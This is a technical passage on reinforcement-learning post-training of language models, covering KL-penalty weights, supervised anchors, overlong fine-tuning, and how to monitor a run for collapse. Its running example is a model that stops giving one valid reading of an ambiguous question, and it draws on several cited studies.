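The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving β, so a developer cannot safely copy a value of β from another project.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman suggests choosing the share of correct responses first and calculating β from it:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\dfrac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\dfrac{1-A}{A}}$$

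Here $\mu$ is the target share of correct responses and $A$ is the reference model's share, which the developer can estimate by sampling. For the Georgia question with both cities in the key, $A$ is 0.8, and a target of 99% gives a β of 0.31. In Dymetman's examples, a target of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

These values are far higher than developers typically use. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would make about one mistake in ten million attempts, even on a question that the reference model gets right only 2% of the time. No language model is that accurate, so at ordinary settings the policy never reaches the optimum. The penalty mainly slows the policy's drift from the reference model, and where the policy ends up depends on the reward and the length of training.

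A developer's options depend on the answer key. If the key accepts every valid reading, a small β does not harm the target, and the main risk is drift during training. Dymetman's toy result suggests starting with a large β and lowering it in stages, although none of these papers shows that this works for a full language model. If the key varies unpredictably between readings, keeping the second reading requires a large β. On the Georgia question, a β of 0.3 keeps Atlanta at 23%, but 4% of answers are wrong and performance on hard questions improves slowly. Correcting the key is better than accepting that trade-off. If the key lists only one reading, no useful setting of β will preserve the other.

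Developers disagree on whether to use the penalty. The objective behind GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, includes it. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers, by Liu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that recommend removing it as too restrictive for long chains of reasoning. A²Search and IntentRL also trained without it, and relied on rewards for covering several answers. Omitting the penalty can therefore work when the policy is rewarded for including the second reading. It is riskier when each response contains one answer, because nothing then pulls the policy back towards a reading that has become rare.

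A developer can also replace the reference model with the current policy partway through a run, which lets the policy keep changing without a change in β. If the policy reaches its optimum every time, ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Under the 60/40 key, Atlanta would fall from 29% after the first round to 7.5% after the tenth. With both cities in the key, the optimum would keep the 5:3 ratio throughout, but any accidental drift towards Tbilisi would become part of the new reference model, and the penalty would then preserve it. The developer should therefore check how often the current policy still gives the second reading before each replacement.

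## Adding supervised anchors before and during training

A KL penalty can only hold the policy near what the reference model already does. A supervised anchor holds it near example responses that the developer chooses, so it can also protect an interpretation that the reference model rarely gives. But if the examples leave out an interpretation, the anchor helps remove it.

Developers can use the examples before or during RL. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL, the model learns to reproduce the examples, and RL starts from the fine-tuned model. In interleaved training, RL stops at intervals for a round of SFT. In combined training, every update contains both a reward term and a supervised term. If developers use SFT only before RL, nothing keeps the model close to the examples during RL unless they add a KL penalty with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

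### The combined loss

Combined training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual RL loss, $D$ is the set of example questions $x$ and responses $y$, $t$ indexes the tokens in a response, and λ is the weight of the anchor. The supervised loss is high when the policy gives the example responses a low probability.

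If the reference model wrote the responses, the average supervised loss on a question is

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y) = H(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Imitating the reference model's responses minimises forward KL, the swapped penalty from the previous section, because the reference model's entropy does not change during training. The developer needs only a file of saved responses to apply this penalty.

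On the illustrative Georgia question, the reference model answers Atlanta 30% of the time. Each tenfold drop in the policy's probability of Atlanta therefore adds 0.3 × log 10, or about 0.69, to the supervised loss.

The supervised loss also remains effective when an interpretation has almost disappeared from the policy's answers, because the examples include Atlanta even if the policy no longer samples it. When Atlanta's probability has fallen to 0.001, a supervised loss on samples from the reference model moves the log ratio of the two cities' probabilities back about 60 times as fast as a standard penalty of the same weight.

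### Which examples protect which readings

The anchor protects a reading only if the examples include it. The table lists the best policy's probabilities of Tbilisi, Atlanta and a wrong answer, in that order, for the Georgia question when λ is 0.1. The calculation uses the formula for the swapped penalty's optimum, replacing each answer's probability under the reference model with its share of the examples. It ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would weaken the anchor relative to the reward.

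| Example answers | Both cities in key | 60/40 key | Only Tbilisi in key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All Tbilisi | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Half Tbilisi, half Atlanta | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Sampled from the reference model | 0.61 / 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.03 / 0.02 |

Examples that contain only Tbilisi do harm even when the answer key is complete. The reward is the same for any mixture of the two cities, so the supervised term determines the mixture and moves the policy entirely to Tbilisi. At the starting probabilities, the supervised term raises the log ratio of Tbilisi to Atlanta by 0.08 per unit of training time, twice as fast as the drift from the reward alone.

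Examples split evenly between the cities produce an even split if the answer key accepts both. They help little if the key lists only Tbilisi, in which case Atlanta keeps a probability of 5%. Raising λ to 1 would increase this to 29%, but would also keep the policy close to its examples on other questions.

Samples from the reference model preserve both readings, but they also preserve the model's mistakes. A developer can filter out the mistakes, but filtering with an answer key that lists only Tbilisi would also remove every Atlanta example.

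Examples can also name both cities in one response, such as "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state". The policy then learns to give both answers every time, but only if the list earns a high enough reward, so the anchor and the reward have to favour the same kind of response. Suppose the key lists only Tbilisi, and the reward is 1 for exactly that answer and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.1 and examples that all name both cities, the best policy gives the list 10% of the time and Tbilisi alone 90% of the time. Under the A²Search reward, the list scores 0.87 with the same key, and the best policy gives it 77% of the time.

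Fine-tuning on examples before RL affects only where the policy starts. If the answer key accepts both Tbilisi and Atlanta and the policy starts with them equally likely, Sinha and colleagues' equation predicts no drift towards either, though sampling noise can still cause some drift. If the key lists only Tbilisi, RL will remove Atlanta whatever the starting split.

### Fine-tuning before RL

Before RL can improve a behaviour, the policy has to produce it at least occasionally. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trained a single model to write formal specifications for programs and then code that provably meets them. Initially, only 0.4% of outputs passed Verus, the program verifier used to check them. At that rate, all eight responses in a group fail about 97% of the time, which leaves GRPO without a gradient.

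Yang fine-tuned the model on the outputs that passed during early RL attempts, then repeated the process. This raised the share of valid outputs to 26.6%. At that rate, only about 8% of groups of eight outputs fail entirely. RL from this starting point, with the benchmark's own problems as seeds, eventually raised the success rate to 81.5%. That result reflects the whole method, including a growing set of training problems, and comes from single runs on one model with three billion parameters.

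The lack of a gradient follows from the arithmetic. Yang also argues that the rare groups with one success can push the policy away from valid outputs. In a group with one success and seven failures, his version of GRPO gives the success an advantage of +7 and each failure −1. The update's direction therefore depends on a very small sample, and the optimiser's momentum can keep moving the policy in that direction through later groups that contribute no gradient. He presents this as a plausible mechanism, not a proof.

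The same argument applies to answers that name both cities. If the policy lists both in 1% of its responses, only about 8% of groups of eight contain such a response, so RL seldom has one to reinforce. If fine-tuning raises the rate to 25%, about 90% of groups contain one. But Yang's method of keeping the model's own successful outputs could narrow the policy before RL starts. If the answer key lists only Tbilisi, every saved example would have Tbilisi as its answer. Even with a complete key, repeated rounds on small samples could lose Atlanta by chance, as rare outputs did in the chains of models that Shumailov and colleagues studied.

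*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning before RL on a different kind of task. The models had to complete requests over several turns by calling tools, such as a flight-booking function, and received a reward of 1 only if the whole interaction was correct. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a tool-use benchmark, and tested them on other questions. The table gives each method's average score out of 100 at the end of training.

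| Training method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| SFT alone | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with a correct response added to each group | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with hints for some responses | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed questions | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus SFT on written critiques | 25.75 | 19.5 |

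GRPO alone led to broken output. The models use special tokens to mark where a tool call begins and where a turn ends, and training raised the probability of these tokens too far. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tokens first appeared inside ordinary sentences, and later most responses contained little else. The run included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.0001.

The collapsed model could still use tools. On ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, it scored 0 with the prompt format from training but 24.75 with ACEBench's own format, close to the untrained model's 26.0.

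On Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning prevented the collapse, but the subsequent RL added only half a point. On Qwen3-1.7B, the fine-tuned model improved at first and then collapsed to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a formatting mismatch. The RL prompts contained the empty reasoning section that Qwen3 uses when its reasoning mode is off, but the fine-tuning examples left it out. A developer can avoid this mismatch by formatting the examples exactly as RL will format its prompts and responses.

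### Supervised training during RL

In Hao and colleagues' comparison, only the interleaved methods beat SFT alone by more than a point. Both versions did so on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B, training on failed questions scored 23.25, against 20.0 for SFT alone, but adding critiques removed the advantage. The table gives one score per method, so differences of a few points may not be reliable.

After each stretch of RL, the researchers collected the questions on which every sampled attempt had failed and fine-tuned the model on known correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the stretches of RL grew from 50 steps to 100 and then 150. The version with critiques also trained the model on GPT-5 mini's explanations of where the model's attempts had gone right or wrong. The correct solutions kept the model's format steady but also taught it new tool use, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of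 anchoring from that of extra teaching.

Two other methods placed the guidance inside the RL update. In one, a correct response replaced one of the eight sampled responses. In the other, two of the eight were sampled with a hint in the prompt, and the researchers removed the hint before computing the update. In both methods, GRPO trains the policy on text that it would not have produced from the original prompt. Hao and colleagues found that the policy drifted further from the reference model under these methods than under plain RL, and they blame this mismatch for the instability. They also suggest that the shared learning rate may have been a problem, since supervised training worked better at ten times the usual RL rate.

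However, neither method adds a separate supervised loss, so their failure is weak evidence about combined training, where the supervised term does not depend on rewards or advantages.

Anchoring the model to one format also made it worse at an unfamiliar one. On ACEBench's unfamiliar format, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 26.0 before training, 8.75 after interleaved training on failed questions, 12.0 with critiques added, and 0 after SFT alone. Scores fell less when the researchers kept the familiar format and changed only the tools and scenarios, from 31.6 before training to 21.6, 25.8 and 24.1 respectively. Some of the apparent stability therefore came from fitting one format very closely.

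Choosing supervised examples from the policy's failures also works better for fixing broken output than for fixing narrowing. If the answer key accepts both Tbilisi and Atlanta, a policy that always says Tbilisi never fails the Georgia question, so no supervised round would bring back Atlanta. If the key lists only Tbilisi and the policy has settled on Atlanta, the method would train it to say Tbilisi instead. To protect both readings, a developer would have to include ambiguous questions in every supervised round, regardless of how much reward the policy earns on them.

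Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, used a supervised loss throughout RL. They trained three small open models to share information in group discussions where each participant could see only part of a table of ratings. To preserve the models' other abilities, they also trained them on the initial model's answers to general prompts. They added one of these examples for every four responses from the policy and gave the supervised loss a weight of 0.1.

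The recipe also applies a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, but only to tokens with an advantage of exactly zero. The penalty thus acts on the parts of a response that the reward does not address, without opposing the reward elsewhere. Every ten optimiser steps, the researchers measured the divergence from the initial model on 170 further examples, but they did not use this to stop training automatically.

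After training, scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 percentage points, so the models had kept most of their general abilities. Chen and colleagues used the imitation loss and the KL penalty together, so these scores do not show how much either contributed. The general prompts were also unrelated to the training task. A similar anchor would protect the answer "Atlanta" only if the prompts included the Georgia question or questions like it.

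Nearly all of this evidence concerns the loss of working output or general ability. Yang distinguishes validity collapse, in which fewer outputs pass a check, from diversity contraction, in which outputs still pass but become less varied. Narrowing on the Georgia question is diversity contraction, because "Tbilisi" is always a valid answer. The experiments did not test whether these anchors preserve different readings, so their use for that purpose is an inference from the loss function.

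### Fine-tuning for too long

Developers often start RL from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, show that this checkpoint can be the worst starting point. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with the same 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

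Before RL, single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.1% after one pass of fine-tuning to 18.7% after 5.8 passes, while the entropy of the model's next token fell from 0.227 to 0.120. During RL, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts peaked at 80.6% for the model with one pass and 48.1% for the model with 5.8. Across all 15 runs, results tended to be better when the model had higher entropy before RL and worse when it had higher accuracy.

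Aphale and Liu attribute this to the number of groups that give GRPO no gradient. With eight responses per group, more than half the groups are entirely right or entirely wrong when the success rate is below 8.3%. The most heavily fine-tuned model started well above that level but fell to 2% by step 200 of RL, a rate at which about 85% of groups give no update. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates of 35% to 41% and showed no reversal. Its best results during RL were between 86.1% and 89.1% at every length of fine-tuning.

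The effect looks smaller in a more thorough evaluation. With 128 samples per problem, the Qwen model scored 59.7% after RL with one pass of fine-tuning and 55.3% with 5.8, a gap of about four points rather than 32. All five versions scored lower after RL than before it. The drop grew with longer fine-tuning, from about 7 points after one pass to 15 after 5.8, but these figures do not support a precise estimate of the effect.

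Neither attempted repair worked. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 reduced the best ten-attempt score of the most heavily fine-tuned model from 52.7% to 46.1% in the one seed tested. It also reduced the score of the version with one pass from 82.4% to 68.4%. Aphale and Liu did not try other weights. A penalty that ties the policy to an already narrow model probably would not restore variety.

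Aphale and Liu also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token, including incorrect ones. This raised single-attempt accuracy before RL to 60%, but the best ten-attempt score during RL was only 21.4%. They argue that smoothing adds entropy in the wrong places because it raises the probability of meaningless tokens as much as that of plausible alternatives. Their threshold cannot explain this failure, since a model that succeeds 60% of the time rarely produces a group of eight attempts with identical rewards. Although low entropy is a warning sign, raising it is not enough to make a model ready for RL.

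### Narrow examples

Fine-tuning can also reduce variety when the examples are too similar. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories each, divided equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about a narrower range of topics. The experiment had no RL and no ambiguous questions, but it closely matches the choice between examples that contain only Tbilisi and examples that contain both cities.

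In released models, fine-tuning can account for most of the loss of diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data. It measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. One version, trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and changed little in later stages. Another version, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and a further 23% of it during preference training.

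The two versions finished with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, so broader examples delayed the loss more than they prevented it. The comparison is imperfect, because the second version started from the fine-tuned first version and the two sets of examples differed in other ways. Versions that went straight from the base model to RL kept 93% of their diversity on average. However, they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the version trained on reasoning examples solved 93%.

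Some of the lost variety came from incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming benchmark, while 83% remained on a test of following instructions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the version trained on two models' examples lost 78% of its diversity. PRISM is the closest of these tests to questions with several valid interpretations, but the measure cannot show which viewpoints disappeared. The researchers advise against taking examples from only one or two models when variety matters.

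Springer and colleagues propose separating the choice of content from the wording of the response. In pretraining, they put tags before each passage that describe it, such as its topic, its location or the people in it. In fine-tuning, the tags come before each response, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns how to respond given the tags without learning which tags are most common in the fine-tuning examples. When someone uses the model, it generates the tags first and then a response that fits them.

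On a story-writing test, the 2.5-billion-parameter base model had an entropy of 8.56, averaged over features such as genre and location. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, while the method with tags reduced it only to 8.30. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was almost identical, at 62.4% and 62.3%.

For the Georgia question, the tag could be "country" or "US state". Fine-tuning on Tbilisi-only examples would teach the model to answer Tbilisi after the tag "country", without teaching it to choose that tag every time. In a later RL stage, the developer would probably have to exclude the tags from the update as well, or the reward could still narrow the model's choice of tag.

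The method is difficult to apply to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter model reached an entropy of 7.06. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 6.64 and the full method 7.67, so most of the benefit depended on pretraining with tags.

### Choosing an anchor

For a policy that gives one answer at a time, the examples should include each valid reading in the proportions the developer wants. Each question needs several examples because a single response sampled from the reference model can show only one reading. With four samples of the Georgia question, the chance that none of them answers Atlanta is 24%, and with ten it is about 3%. If the policy should list answers or ask what the user means, the examples should do the same. They should also include clear questions with plain answers, or the policy may learn to hedge on everything.

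The effective weight of the supervised loss depends on whether the training software sums or averages it over tokens. For a 200-token response, the sum is 200 times the average, so Chen and colleagues' value of 0.1 is not safe to copy without checking which one the software uses. Their ratio of one supervised example to four policy responses is easier to reuse, but it only controls how often examples appear. A short trial can show whether a weight preserves the second reading without stopping progress on hard questions.

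Fine-tuning before RL makes sense when the policy rarely produces a valid response, or never produces the kind of response the developer wants to reward. It should stop once most groups contain both successes and failures, even if accuracy is still rising. In Aphale and Liu's more thorough evaluation, both models did best after 1.9 passes through the examples. They also propose treating a next-token entropy below 0.18 as a warning, but they set that threshold on one Qwen model and do not claim it applies to others. For ambiguous questions, a more direct check is to sample the fine-tuned model and count the interpretations it gives.

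If the policy is stable at the start but stops producing one of the valid interpretations during RL, the supervised anchor has to continue during training. Interleaving rounds of SFT with RL is simple and allows a separate learning rate for SFT, but the policy can drift between rounds. A combined SFT and RL loss acts at every step, but it adds a weight that needs tuning. Hao and colleagues got better results from interleaving than from adding correct responses to GRPO groups, but they did not compare interleaving with a combined loss.

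The two kinds of anchor also require different resources. A KL penalty needs no examples, but the developer has to keep the reference model available and run it on the policy's responses throughout training. With a supervised anchor, the developer can use the reference model once to write the examples, then discard it. Chen and colleagues' ratio increases the number of training responses by a quarter, although the extra ones need no new sampling from the policy. Checking that the examples cover every reading can take more resources than the computation.

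A KL penalty applies to every RL question and discourages changes throughout the response, including in reasoning that no example covers. The supervised loss directly protects only the example responses, and its effect on other questions depends on how similarly the model processes them. The supervised loss works better for restoring a rare interpretation or teaching a new kind of answer, while the penalty is better at limiting drift that the developer did not anticipate. Using both is reasonable, but neither replaces a complete answer key, because developers usually choose the examples using the same key.

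## Monitoring a run and responding to collapse

A policy can stop giving one of the valid interpretations even with a complete answer key, a KL penalty and a supervised anchor, so the developer has to check for this during the run. Most training software logs reward, entropy and KL divergence, which usually show when output is breaking down but are poor at revealing this narrowing.

### How reward can rise while coverage falls

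Coverage is the number of known readings that the policy answers correctly in a fixed number of samples. Measuring it requires a held-out set of ambiguous questions with verified readings. The table tracks the illustrative Georgia policy under an answer key that lists only Tbilisi. It gives the average coverage for eight samples, and the spread of reward is the standard deviation of the reward.

| Measure | Start | Middle | End |
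|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tbilisi / Atlanta / wrong answer | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Spread of reward | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Readings covered, out of 2 | 1.94 | 1.61 | 1.08 |

Suppose another policy is learning the capital of Australia. It starts with Canberra at 0.5, Sydney at 0.3 and other wrong answers at 0.2, and ends with Canberra at 0.98, Sydney at 0.01 and other wrong answers at 0.01. Its reward, spread, entropy and KL at the start and end are identical to those in the table. Only coverage distinguishes this policy, which has corrected a mistake, from the Georgia policy, which has lost a valid reading.

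*Evaluation Blindness* defines a measurement as blind to a failure if it gives the same values as in a healthy system and no other signal in use reveals the difference. Scores for single outputs are blind to narrowing because they don't measure the mix of answers. A language model judge helps only if it is given several outputs and prompted to assess their diversity.

The paper makes a conceptual argument, but it cites a case from deployed AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. It also separates failures that an additional measure would catch from failures that can't be detected from the available signals. An additional measure would catch narrowing if the key lists both cities, because the developer can count the answers. But if nobody has recorded that Atlanta is valid, the developer may see it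 disappear from the logs and still be unable to tell from them that it was correct.

Coverage depends on the number of samples, so that number has to stay fixed throughout the run. A policy that answers Atlanta 10% of the time will do so at least once in 57% of sets of eight samples, but in 97% of sets of 32. The developer should also record how often each reading appears, because average coverage can understate the decline of a single reading. In the middle column of the table, Atlanta's probability has fallen by almost two thirds, while average coverage has fallen by only a sixth.

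The held-out set also has to be large enough. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes using about 36 questions per dataset to choose checkpoints of a search agent. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but 55.6% on a later test with 500 questions. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

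### What the standard logs can miss

Averaging entropy and KL over tokens can hide a change confined to the answer. In a 200-token response whose reasoning stays as varied as before, the Georgia policy's entropy and KL change by less than 0.005 per token. Verma suggests intervening when entropy per token stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, or when KL exceeds about 0.5. Narrowing on a few questions would probably trigger neither rule.

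These thresholds are only starting points, and low entropy can accompany successful learning. Verma stopped one run because its entropy was too low, but after he resumed it, the run beat the alternatives on held-out accuracy per training step. The book therefore recommends using held-out accuracy to decide when to stop a run once it is known to be stable. For ambiguous questions, that accuracy has to include coverage, or the policy could narrow while its score improves.

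The spread of reward within a group is zero whether the responses are all correct, all wrong or all abstentions. Logging the share of each kind of group separately makes the spread easier to interpret.

The gradient norm measures the size of an update before any limit is applied. It can jump when training becomes unstable, but it tends to shrink as a policy narrows, because fewer groups produce an update. A low value may therefore look like ordinary convergence.

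The average reward rose during the drift into abstention that Che and colleagues measured, but the drift is visible in the rate of answering. The developer should track the rates of answering and of asking for clarification separately for ambiguous and clear questions. If half the questions are ambiguous, an overall clarification rate of 50% could mean that the policy asks exactly when it should, or that it asks at random.

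Response length and the share of responses that the software cannot parse are also easy to record. If parsing errors are common in evaluation but absent in training, Verma advises checking whether the two use different prompt templates.

### Early signs in RAGEN

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for signals that precede collapse. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on a simulated shopping site and three simple games, Bandit (a choice between uncertain payoffs), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and Frozen Lake (crossing slippery ice). On Bandit, the models reasoned in varied ways at first but later repeated fixed phrases, a pattern the paper calls the "Echo Trap".

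With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of reward dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was still near its best, and the mean reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, about 50 steps before the reward peaked. On Sokoban, the spread and the mean fell together near step 10, so the spread could not serve as an early warning.

Spikes in the gradient norm came later, at step 170 on Bandit, 110 on Sokoban and 90 on Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues found that runs were unlikely to recover after such a spike. Entropy fell steadily in a successful GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but rose rapidly or fluctuated in GRPO runs that collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban. A sudden rise in entropy therefore deserves as much attention as a sudden fall.

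The researchers also tried training only on the prompts whose rewards varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. This filtering helped GRPO only modestly.

This filter could make matters worse on ambiguous questions. Under the Tbilisi-only key, the Georgia question starts with the largest possible spread, so the filter would keep it and drop questions with sound keys that the policy answers more consistently. This is an inference, because the evidence comes from games rather than ambiguous questions. Still, the risk is a good reason to audit the key before filtering.

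### When entropy stays high

Entropy is usually calculated for one question at a time, so it cannot show whether responses depend on the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, call this failure "template collapse". The model's reasoning still varies between samples, but it follows the same templates whatever the input. They divide the total variety of the reasoning into two parts:

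$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning. Developers already log $H(Z\mid X)$, the entropy of the reasoning for a given input, averaged over inputs. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

The same formula works for answers. The table below illustrates this, assuming users ask for the capitals of Georgia and France equally often.

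| Answers about Georgia | Answers about France | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Half Tbilisi, half Atlanta | Always Paris | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Always Tbilisi | Always Paris | 0 | 0.69 |
| Half Tbilisi, half Atlanta | Half Tbilisi, half Atlanta | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always Tbilisi | Always Tbilisi | 0 | 0 |

The policy that gives the same mix of Tbilisi and Atlanta to both questions has the highest entropy, but its mutual information is zero. Mutual information does not detect narrowing, since it is 0.69 whether the policy gives both readings of the Georgia question or only Tbilisi, so measuring coverage is still necessary.

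Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information from the reasoning sampled for a batch of prompts, by calculating the probability the model assigns to each text under every prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that are most likely under their own prompt. With 64 prompts, chance accuracy is 1.56%, and a score near that level means the reasoning has stopped depending on the input. The method needs no second model, but eight samples for each of 64 prompts require calculating 32,768 likelihoods.

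One version of this measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. This supports choosing mutual information over entropy, but 0.39 is too weak to justify stopping a run on this measure alone. The measure is also computed only from the reasoning. A policy could discuss France in its reasoning and then decline to answer, as it does for every other question, so the final responses need a separate comparison.

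RAGEN-2 also gives a reason to be cautious about raising β. The paper sorted prompts by reward variance and measured the gradients from the reward and from the KL and entropy terms. The reward gradient was weak on low-variance prompts, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same size on all prompts. The paper concludes that the KL and entropy terms dominate on low-variance prompts and erase differences between inputs.

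The measurements show how strong the KL and entropy terms are, but not that both push every response towards the same text. A reference model answers questions about Georgia and France differently, so a pull towards it should preserve some of that difference. An entropy bonus doesn't pull towards a reference model. Wang and colleagues report that training on high-variance prompts improved performance and made responses depend more on the input, but their filter has the same problem with incomplete answer keys as the filter in the earlier study.

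### One collapse and two attempts at repair

In Verma's coding run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and responses shrank to about four tokens. The run had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and it trained all of the model's weights on about 280 problems.

In the next version, Verma added a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, a method that blocks updates on a small fraction of tokens with both high probability and high advantage. These tokens contribute most to the fall in entropy. The run did not collapse, but Verma made both changes together, so it is unclear which one helped.

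A later version with a constant learning rate collapsed again around step 20. The sixth version lowered the learning rate gradually, strengthened Clip-Cov and set the KL weight to 0.01. With these changes, the run remained stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but the model still was not learning the task. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward had fallen from 0.196 to 0.181.

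Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, tested a repair that returns to an earlier checkpoint. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to investigate questions using text and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Their rule detects a collapse when average entropy falls sharply while answer correctness stays flat over several consecutive checks. It uses correctness instead of the full reward so that penalties for behaviour such as repeated searches do not hide a plateau.

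To repair the run, Tai and colleagues restored the model and the optimiser's state from step 20, raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Compared with the original run after step 20, the resumed run eventually recovered its entropy, drifted more slowly from the reference model and scored higher in validation.

This evidence is limited because the reported model comes from step 25, only five steps after the restart, and the researchers changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together. The model also scored 42.3% on validation with a limit of 75 rounds of tool use, but 35.7% with a limit of 50, so the comparison with the original run is fair only if both had the same limit.

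Verma had worse results with an entropy bonus active throughout training. In two versions of a search agent, a weak bonus did not stop entropy from falling, while a strong one raised it until the text became incoherent. Five steps are too few to show whether the bonus in Tai and colleagues' run would eventually have caused the same problem.

Their rule might also fail to detect narrowing, because measured correctness under the Tbilisi-only key keeps rising as Atlanta disappears and never plateaus. A fall in held-out coverage would be a better trigger, although neither study tested one. The developer also needs a checkpoint from before the fall. If a run saves every ten steps and keeps only its two latest checkpoints, both may date from after the model stopped giving the Atlanta reading.

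### Choosing a response

The answer key should be the first thing to check, because further training will use it, and neither returning to an earlier checkpoint nor increasing β corrects for a missing answer.

If the key is complete and the reference model still gives the missing reading, the developer can return to a checkpoint that also gives it and continue training with a larger β, since the penalty is better at preventing narrowing than at reversing it. If the reference model no longer gives the reading, the developer needs supervised examples that include it.

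In the table, "tested" means that researchers tried the response on a language model. Most researchers used it from the start of training rather than to repair a run already in progress. The table marks which tests used ambiguous questions.

| Sign | Likely grade | First check | Response | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage falls while reward rises | Narrowing | Is the missing answer in the key? | Correct the key if it is not | Tested by Zhang and colleagues, including on ambiguous questions; inferred as a repair |
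| Coverage falls although the key is complete | Narrowing | Can the policy earn full reward with one reading? | Change the reward to favour several answers or rare correct ones | Tested by Saparina and Lapata on ambiguous questions and by Sinha and colleagues on puzzles |
| One reading becomes less common, but the reference model still gives it | Early narrowing | Which checkpoint last gave both readings? | Return to that checkpoint and raise β | Inferred |
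| The policy and the reference model both rarely give a reading | Narrowing | Do the supervised examples include it? | Add supervised data | Inferred |
| The answer rate falls on clear questions | Constant response | Are the answers still correct when the policy has to give one? | Change the reward to require an answer and a confidence | Tested by Che and colleagues |
| The policy asks for clarification equally often on clear and ambiguous questions | Constant response | How much does asking cost, and how many training questions are clear? | Change the cost of asking or add clear questions | Cost tested on ambiguous questions in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies*; adding clear questions inferred |
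| Entropy is steady but retrieval accuracy is near chance | Constant response | Do unrelated questions get similar responses? | Audit the key, then train on questions with more varied rewards | Filtering tested by Wang and colleagues |
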